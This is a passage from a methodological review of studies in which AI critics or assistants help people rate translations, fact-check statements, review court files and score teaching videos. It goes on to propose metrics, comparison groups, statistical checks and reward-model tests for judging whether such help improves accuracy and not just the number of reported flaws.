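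The average scores may explain this. Both groups gave damaged translations 52.6 on average, but assisted raters gave the intact versions 75.8 and unassisted raters gave them 79.5. The intact versions looked worse with the program's marks already on the page, so the gap between intact and damaged scores was smaller. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the marks may have lowered scores by drawing attention to a translation's bad points.

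This test used a crude flaw, random words, and the two groups differed in their training as well as in the help they had. There is also no significance test for the fall from 86% to 76%. The result shows that raters can mark more planted flaws and give less accurate scores in the same experiment, but it isn't strong evidence that the help caused the decline.

The rise in agreement between raters is also hard to interpret, because raters who see the same marks can make the same mistakes. Zouhar and colleagues treat the rise as a sign of better evaluation and point out that people, not the program, gave the scores. But the program, which runs on GPT-4, and the assisted raters both ranked GPT-4 as the best translation system. They warn that this indicates a bias towards translations by the same model. Such a bias would raise agreement while making the ranking of systems less accurate.

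### Help with checking facts

Jain and colleagues directly measured the accuracy of raters' verdicts but did not count flaws. Raters judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and the researchers compared these verdicts with the majority view of three people trained in fact-checking. The assisting model searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave its own verdict.

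Across all 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time, and unassisted individuals were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore wanted people to judge these sentences and the model to judge the rest. They tested nine forms of help for the 280 sentences, each with a separate group of about 72 people.

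Showing the search results and selected quotations without the model's reasoning or verdict was the only form of assistance that improved accuracy significantly. The table compares it with showing everything except the model's confidence. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| Help shown | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
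| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The model's reasoning and verdict helped people a lot when the model was right and misled them about as much when it was wrong. At these rates, adding the reasoning and verdict would work better than showing only the evidence if the model were right more than about 74% of the time. A critic's comments are closer to the third row than to the second, because each comment argues that something is wrong. A list of relevant passages would let raters draw their own conclusion.

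The gain from evidence alone could be due to chance, because the study tested nine forms of help. If none of them had a real effect, there would still be roughly a one in five chance of at least one result as significant as this one. The researchers then repeated this form of help with more people and combined their verdicts with the model's. Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. But the unassisted verdicts in that comparison came from an earlier round, and many of the assisted raters could have had practice since then.

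A third round, with about 470 people in each group, suggests that practice mattered. The raters now reached 74.1% on the difficult sentences without any help, about the same as raters with evidence had reached before. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them everything, including the model's confidence, lowered it to 70.0%. This decline was statistically significant, but the sentences had been selected because the model was unsure about them. Help that makes a beginner more accurate may therefore have no effect on the same person's accuracy a few months later, or may even lower it.

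The two studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) give another reason for caution. They tested whether more structured help would make people more accurate than simply letting them consult a model, and found no overall gain. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, in subjects where they probably knew nothing relevant that the model didn't. A gain is harder to show here than in a comparison with no help, because both groups could already consult a capable model. The forms of help were also simple, so the result doesn't rule out better ones.

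### Fewer objections and better verdicts in court files

The clearest improvement was in legal review. In the United States, a court can issue a default judgment against a person who doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Court staff are supposed to check first that the claim meets legal requirements, such as including evidence of when the debtor last paid. The files in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* averaged about 55 pages, and court staff in Los Angeles have around four minutes per file.

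The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes per case to decide which of seven requirements were satisfied. The assistant recommended a verdict on each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. The reference verdicts were the majority verdicts of three other reviewers.

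Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and students spent 26% less time on each requirement. Both differences were highly significant. Rejecting a requirement means reporting a defect, so the number of defects each group reported can be calculated from the published precision and recall. These calculations use rounded figures and cover the five requirements that at least one case failed.

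| | Unassisted | Assisted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects reported | about 195 | about 145 | –25% |
| Real defects found (of 89) | 67 | 75 | +12% |
| False defects reported | about 128 | about 70 | –45% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 92% | +7 points |

With the assistant, students found slightly more real defects (the valid count rose by 12%) and reported far fewer false ones. Wrong verdicts fell from about 150 to 84, and nearly nine-tenths of that improvement came from fewer wrong rejections. A study that published only the reported count would have concluded that the assistant made students worse at finding defects. Even the valid count would not have shown most of the benefit.

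The assistant's design probably explains much of this. A student who can't find the date of the last payment in 55 pages may conclude that it isn't there. The assistant could quote the line with the date and mark the requirement as met. A critic that only lists flaws can't correct this kind of mistake, because it never marks anything as correct. The quotations also made the advice quick to check, and students caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

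Assisted students also judged the most serious defects more accurately, but only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a case that the court should have rejected outright. Unassisted students caught 8 of these and assisted students caught 9. In the other cases, the share that students correctly found no grounds to reject outright rose from 82% without assistance to 91% with it.

The benefit might differ in a real court. The students often rejected requirements, so they had many wrong rejections to avoid. The court had granted judgment in all 188 cases that the researchers audited, including the defective ones. If court staff tend to approve too much, an assistant would have to make them reject more cases, and this experiment gives only limited evidence that it would.

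### Spotting a mistake and leaving the rating alone

*EduPanel* gives some insight into what raters do between noticing a problem and changing a rating. Twelve experts first scored twelve teaching videos alone, rating each on ten qualities from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's scores and explanations, some of which the researchers had altered.

Where the researchers had left the AI's scores unaltered, the experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. This probably overstates the gain, because the person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments. With reference scores based only on the experts' original ratings, the improvement shrinks from 0.14 to between 0.05 and 0.10. Nobody rated the videos a second time without the AI, so some of the gain may come from rating them twice.

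The AI did notice at least one serious flaw that all twelve experts had missed. The narrator of a biology video said that cells copy their DNA in prophase I, a stage of cell division, but they copy it before division begins. The experts had all accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The researchers found at most 16 cases where the AI seemed to be right and the experts, on average, were not.

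The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered scores, compared with 10% of the correct ones. But they revised their own ratings about equally often, for 21% of altered scores and 17% of correct ones. The researchers conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI judgment without changing their ratings.

An expert who decides that the AI's score is wrong has no reason to change their own, so leaving it alone may be the right response. The errors were in the altered AI scores, not in the videos, so the result doesn't show that people ignore real flaws when they rate. The low rate of revision for correct AI scores is more relevant, because those scores could have improved the experts' ratings. But some experts had probably given a good rating to begin with, and the study doesn't separate them from experts who should have changed their rating and didn't.

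### Flaws and accuracy side by side

Only the translation and court studies measured both flaws found and accuracy in the same people. In translation, the count rose steeply while one measure of accuracy improved and another got worse. In the court study, the reported count fell while accuracy rose, although the valid count did rise. The reported count was a poor guide to accuracy in both. The OpenAI experiment on summaries, which produced the best-known count, can't show whether the count tracks accuracy for summaries because it had no correct ratings to compare with.

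| Study and task | Effect of help on flaws found | Effect of help on the overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, model-written summaries | About 50% more reported | Average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9; accuracy unknown |
| Saunders and colleagues, comparing answers | No count | Gain within noise for model critiques; significant gain for human critiques |
| McAleese and colleagues, competition programs | No count | No significant gain in accuracy |
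| McAleese and colleagues, "flawless" answers | Serious problem reported in 24% of flagged answers | More low ratings, but no fair comparison group; accuracy unknown |
| Zouhar and colleagues, translations | 0.45 to 1.63 errors marked per segment; planted damage marked 56% to 71% of the time | Agreement with experts rose from 0.24 to 0.29; intact version scored higher in 76% of cases, down from 86% |
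| Jain and colleagues, difficult sentences, evidence only | No count | Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%; no gain with practised raters |
| Jain and colleagues, difficult sentences, full AI output, practised raters | No count | Accuracy fell from 74.1% to 70.0% |
| *Confirmation bias*, two-answer questions | No count | No overall gain over consulting a model |
| *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, court files | Reported defects fell by about 25%; real defects found rose by 12% | Average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94% |
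| *EduPanel*, teaching videos | No count | Average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, with no control group |

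## What should a study report alongside the count?

Usability researchers faced this question long before AI critics existed. By the early 1990s they had several methods of looking for problems in software and wanted to know which was best. Their experiments typically compared how many problems each method found, according to Cockton's *Usability Evaluation*. Later researchers criticised this practice and proposed other measures, most of which also suit studies of AI critics.

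### The case against counting problems

Gray and Salzman (1998), in *Damaged Merchandise?*, reviewed five influential experiments of this kind and found serious faults in all of them. Their most important objection concerned what the experiments measured. A reported problem may be real (a hit) or not (a false alarm), and an evaluator who reports nothing may have overlooked a problem (a miss) or been right not to report one (a correct rejection). Four of the five experiments counted the problems evaluators named, which adds hits to false alarms and ignores misses and correct rejections.

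Gray and Salzman knew of only one attempt to test whether fixing the problems on such a list made software easier to use. R. W. Bailey and colleagues had five people use a program, fixed two problems they had observed, and found that five other people performed better with the new version. Further fixes brought no further improvement, and neither did correcting all 29 problems from a published inspection. A second experiment, with a graphical version of the program and a list of 43 problems, had the same result. However, Bailey's team measured only how long people took, so the other fixes may have helped in ways they didn't measure.

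Hornbæk (2010), in *Dogmas in the assessment of usability evaluation methods*, extended the critique to seven habits of thought, including using inadequate measures, treating a comparison as a contest with a winner and a loser, assuming that every reported problem is real, and taking a simplistic view of how evaluators work. Woolrych, Hornbæk and colleagues (2011), in *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes*, describe an experiment in which evaluators followed written guidelines. The evaluators said that 34% of the problems they reported came from earlier experience with the software, and that they had come across another 23% as a side effect of applying the guidelines. A simple count would have included all of these in the guidelines' total. Similarly, an assisted rater finds some of the flaws they report without any help from the critic.

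Hornbæk also objected that researchers concentrated on evaluation and neglected design. In *Studying usability evaluation to improve its practical utility*, Frøkjær and Hornbæk cite the argument that these methods are meant to change a design, not to find problems. Developers of a large web application told them in interviews that most of the reported problems confirmed what they already knew. The developers got more use out of redesign suggestions.

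### Thoroughness, validity and effectiveness

Hartson, Andre and Williges (2003), in *Criteria For Evaluating Usability Evaluation Methods*, proposed a set of measures for comparing methods. Andre (2000), in *Determining the Effectiveness of the Usability Problem Inspector*, a dissertation that the other two supervised, defines the main ones as

thoroughness = real problems found / real problems that exist

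validity = real problems found / all problems reported

effectiveness = thoroughness × validity.

Thoroughness is the same as recall, and validity is the same as precision. In Andre's example, the software has 20 real problems, and a method reports 30 problems, of which 10 are real. Thoroughness is 10/20 = 0.50, validity is 10/30 = 0.33, and effectiveness, their product, is about 0.17.

A method can find many of the problems while few of its reports lead to changes, or the reverse. In a comparison Andre lists, heuristic evaluation (checking software against a short list of principles) found 31% of the problems, more than any other method, but developers made changes for only 17% of its reports. Cognitive walkthrough (going through a task step by step as a user would) found only 15% of the problems, but developers made changes for 73% of its reports. Only one person applied each method, so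 this is weak evidence about the methods themselves.

Multiplying the two measures gives a single score that hides which kind of mistake a rater makes. Suppose a set of summaries has 20 flaws. One rater reports 10 flaws, all real, and another reports 40, including all 20. Both score 0.5, although the first missed half the flaws and the second reported 20 that don't exist. An editor checking medical summaries might prefer the second rater, and an editor with little time might prefer the first.

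The product of recall and precision also ignores severity, and it can't credit a rater for leaving a sound answer alone, because recall is zero divided by zero when an answer has no flaws. A study should therefore report recall and precision separately and add a measure of what raters do with sound answers.

Andre also warns against building the list of real problems by combining everything the compared methods found. Every report is then on the list, so every method has a validity of 100% unless someone independently removes the false reports first.

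*Is the notion of validity valid in HCI practice?* argues that nobody can calculate these measures in an ordinary usability study, which aims to improve a particular product. The paper accepts that they make sense for comparing methods, which is the aim of most studies of critics.

### Which groups to compare

At a minimum, a study should report results for both assisted and unassisted raters. Gray and Salzman recommend assigning people to groups at random from the same pool. In one experiment they reviewed, two of the three people in one group had 20 and 40 hours of experience with the software, and people in the other groups had none, so nobody could tell whether that group's results came from its method or its experience.

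Both groups should also use the same form for reporting flaws, as far as possible. Woolrych and colleagues describe studies in which a more detailed form raised validity from 31% to between 48% and 63% with the same inspection method. If only the assisted raters have to give a reason for each flaw, the form could produce a difference that looks like an effect of the critic.

Comparing assisted and unassisted raters can't show whether the person adds anything to the critic. To test that, researchers can score the critic's unedited list as if a rater had submitted it, which requires no additional raters. To get a verdict from the critic alone, they also need a rule, such as rejecting any summary in which the critic reports a serious flaw.

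The critic is also an additional reviewer, and a second person might have helped just as much. Suppose each rater finds a share *p* of the flaws, independently of other raters, and all flaws are equally easy to find. Andre gives the standard formula for the share that *n* people find between them:

share found = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each rater independently finds a share *p* of the flaws, two raters together are expected to find *p* × (2 − *p*) of them, so the second rater increases the number of distinct flaws found by a fraction 1 − *p*. For example, if each rater finds half of the flaws, a second unassisted rater increases the count by 50%. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because people tend to notice the same obvious flaws. A cheaper comparison asks unassisted raters to keep looking for as long as assisted raters take.

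A study could also have some raters finish their own review before they see any critiques. Researchers can then see what each rater found alone and what changed afterwards, and the critiques can't discourage raters from searching the rest of the answer during the first review. But part of any improvement may come from looking at the answer twice, so another group should take a second look without critiques.

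### From raw reports to a results table

The following invented study uses 40 summaries. Twenty have one serious planted flaw each, and the other 20 are sound apart from small omissions. Eight unassisted and eight assisted raters review five summaries each, so each group covers all 40. Eight more unassisted raters repeat the reviews so that the researchers can combine two unassisted raters' lists of flaws for each summary.

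One summary is about the closure of a bridge. The planted flaw is that the bridge will close for nine days, when the source gives nine weeks. The assisted rater submits four reports:

| Report | After merging | Check against the source |
|---|---|---|
| The closure lasts nine weeks, not nine days | Flaw 1 | Real, serious, planted |
| The summary gives the wrong length for the closure | Flaw 1 again | – |
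| The summary leaves out the bus diversion | Flaw 2 | Real, minor |
| The summary doesn't say who is paying | Flaw 3 | False, since the summary names the county |

The assisted rater reports four flaws, which merge into three, and two of those three are valid. The unassisted rater reports only the missing bus diversion, misses the planted flaw and accepts the summary.

Judges who don't know which group wrote a report do the same for all 40 summaries. The example is simplified in two ways: raters reject a flawed summary only if they find its planted flaw, and all other real flaws are minor. When two raters review a summary, it counts as rejected if either rejects it.

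| | Unassisted | Assisted | Critic alone | Two unassisted raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 50 | 90 | 120 | 100 |
| Flaws after merging | 48 | 78 | 100 | 70 |
| Valid flaws | 40 | 60 | 52 | 55 |
| Precision after merging | 83% | 77% | 52% | 79% |
| Planted (serious) flaws found, of 20 | 12 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Minor valid flaws | 28 | 45 | 39 | 40 |
| False flaws reported in sound summaries | 3 | 9 | 24 | 6 |
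| Sound summaries rejected, of 20 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Correct verdicts, of 40 | 30 (75%) | 32 (80%) | 24 (60%) | 31 (78%) |
| Rater minutes per summary | 8 | 9 | 0 | 16 |

Assisted raters reported 80% more flaws than unassisted raters, but the gain was 63% after merging and 50% for valid flaws. They found 61% more minor flaws but only 25% more serious ones. They also reported three times as many false flaws in sound summaries, though they rejected only one more of these summaries than unassisted raters did. They reached two more correct verdicts out of 40, an improvement of 5 percentage points, and took one minute longer per summary.

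Compared with the two unassisted raters in the last column, one assisted rater found only 9% more valid flaws and the same number of planted ones. In this comparison, the main advantage of assistance is speed, since it took 9 minutes of raters' time per summary instead of 16. A study with only the first two columns would not have shown this. Such an advantage would also be easy to miss in the wider literature, since only two of the 19 usability comparisons that Andre reviewed reported how long a method took.

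The critic alone found more valid flaws than an unassisted rater, but its verdicts were much worse because it rejected nine sound summaries. The assisted raters contributed by dismissing false flaws.

The critic's list also helps to show where assisted raters did worse. Suppose the 15 planted flaws they found included all 13 that the critic listed and only 2 of the 7 it missed. If unassisted raters found 8 of the 13 and 4 of the 7, help may have made raters search less carefully for flaws beyond the list. If the assisted raters had first matched that result by reviewing the summaries alone, and then accepted the other 5 flaws from the critic, they would have found 17 instead of 15, though this would have taken longer.

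### How certain are the results?

A study that treats the 60 valid flaws as 60 separate pieces of evidence will make its result look more certain than it is. The flaws came from only eight people and are not independent, because a careful rater reports many flaws in every summary and every rater reports many in a bad one.

Gray and Salzman call participants who are much better or worse than average "Wildcards". Suppose the eight assisted raters found 20, 7, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5 valid flaws. Excluding the first rater, the other seven found 40 flaws in 35 summaries, or 1.14 per summary. Unassisted raters found 1 per summary, so leaving out that one rater cuts the gain from assistance from 50% to 14%.

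A common formula shows how much information a study loses when the same raters contribute several reviews each:

variance inflation = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of reviews per rater and *ρ* measures how similar one rater's results are to each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five reviews per rater and a *ρ* of 0.3, the inflation is 2.2. The 40 reviews then contain about as much information as 18 reviews by 18 different people.

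If raters work in teams, the sample size is the number of teams. Gray and Salzman point out that one experiment seemed to have three people in each of two groups, but each group had worked as a single team, so the sample size was one per group.

Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole summaries. A computer draws 40 summaries at random from the original 40, allowing repeats and keeping all the reports on each summary together, then recalculates the gain. It repeats both steps thousands of times and gives the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Researchers should do the same with raters, or use a statistical model that allows for differences among raters and among summaries. With only eight raters per group, any such range will be rough.

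The verdicts in the example are even less certain than the counts. The two groups differed on eight summaries, with assisted raters right about five and unassisted raters right about three. Eight coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven 73% of the time. If the groups kept disagreeing on a fifth of summaries, a study would need roughly 600 summaries for an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 5 percentage points, and more to allow for differences between raters. The need for so many summaries helps explain why researchers find counts attractive.

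A table with ten rows also gives researchers ten chances to find an impressive number. Gray and Salzman warn against comparisons chosen after seeing the data, so a study should state in advance which row it will treat as its main result.

### What to leave out when money is short

Few studies can afford every group and every check. Each omission costs a particular claim:

| If a study leaves out | It can't claim |
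|---|---|
| Checks on the reported flaws | that the additional flaws are real |
| Planted flaws | to know what share of serious flaws raters still miss |
| Sound answers | that raters don't reject more good work |
| Independent severity grades | that raters find more of the flaws that matter |
| The critic alone | that the person improves on the critic |
| A second unassisted rater or extra time | that a critic is better than more human effort |
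| Critiques shown after the rater's own review | to know whether the list changes how raters search |
| Verdicts with known right answers | that judgments are more accurate |

The delayed critiques are probably the first thing to drop, since they mostly help to explain a result. Independent severity grades matter less if all the planted flaws are serious. Researchers can also check only a random sample of the reports. In the example, the unassisted and assisted raters wrote 140 reports between them. At three minutes each, checking all of them would take seven hours, compared with about 11 hours for the reviews. Checking half would save three and a half hours but make the estimate of precision somewhat less certain.

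Sound answers are worth keeping to expose raters who reject too much, and software can record time at almost no cost.

If the aim is better verdicts, researchers could drop the count. Once they have prepared flawed and sound summaries, they can score every verdict automatically, without merging or checking any reports. They could use the savings to add more summaries and raters. However, they would learn little about why verdicts improved or failed to improve.

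### Training a model as the final test

Accurate verdicts may still not be the final goal. Andre distinguishes an ultimate criterion, which is what people want, from an actual criterion, which is what they can measure. Military commanders want an aircraft that will help win a battle, but before the battle they can only measure things like its speed and altitude. When ratings are used to train a model, the ultimate criterion is that model's quality. For an editor who only has to decide which summaries to publish, the ultimate criterion is correct decisions.

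McAleese and colleagues describe an ideal test that compares models trained on assisted and unassisted ratings. Its result could differ from that of comparing the ratings' accuracy. Suppose unassisted raters choose the worse of two answers 25% of the time, with no pattern to their mistakes. Assisted raters do so only 20% of the time, but nearly always because the critic reported more flaws in the longer answer. With enough ratings, the unassisted raters' mistakes largely cancel out. The assisted raters' mistakes nearly all favor the shorter answer, so a model trained on their ratings could learn that shorter answers are better and might turn out worse than one trained on the less accurate ratings.

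The test is rare because it is expensive. Researchers have to collect separate ratings for each condition, train a reward model on each set, and then train and evaluate a final model. Finding the best balance between catching real bugs and avoiding false ones would mean repeating this process for each balance tested, which McAleese and colleagues call "prohibitively expensive."

If each run needed 10,000 reviews, and each review took the 50 minutes that their contractors typically spent, a run would take more than 8,000 hours of work. Testing four critic settings and an unassisted baseline would take more than 40,000 hours, not counting the cost of computing.

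Even then, each condition would have produced only one model. Two training runs on the same ratings can produce models of different quality by chance, so researchers would need several runs per condition to isolate the critic's effect. They would also have to judge the final models. They could run tests on code, but for summaries they would again depend on raters, who may overlook the same flaws as before.

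Researchers could run a simpler version by training only the reward models, one on assisted ratings and one on unassisted ratings. They could then test each on pairs of answers where the better one is known, and count how often it scores that answer higher. This would show whether consistent mistakes in the ratings carry over to the reward model, but not how much harm they do once a language model is trained to score well on it.
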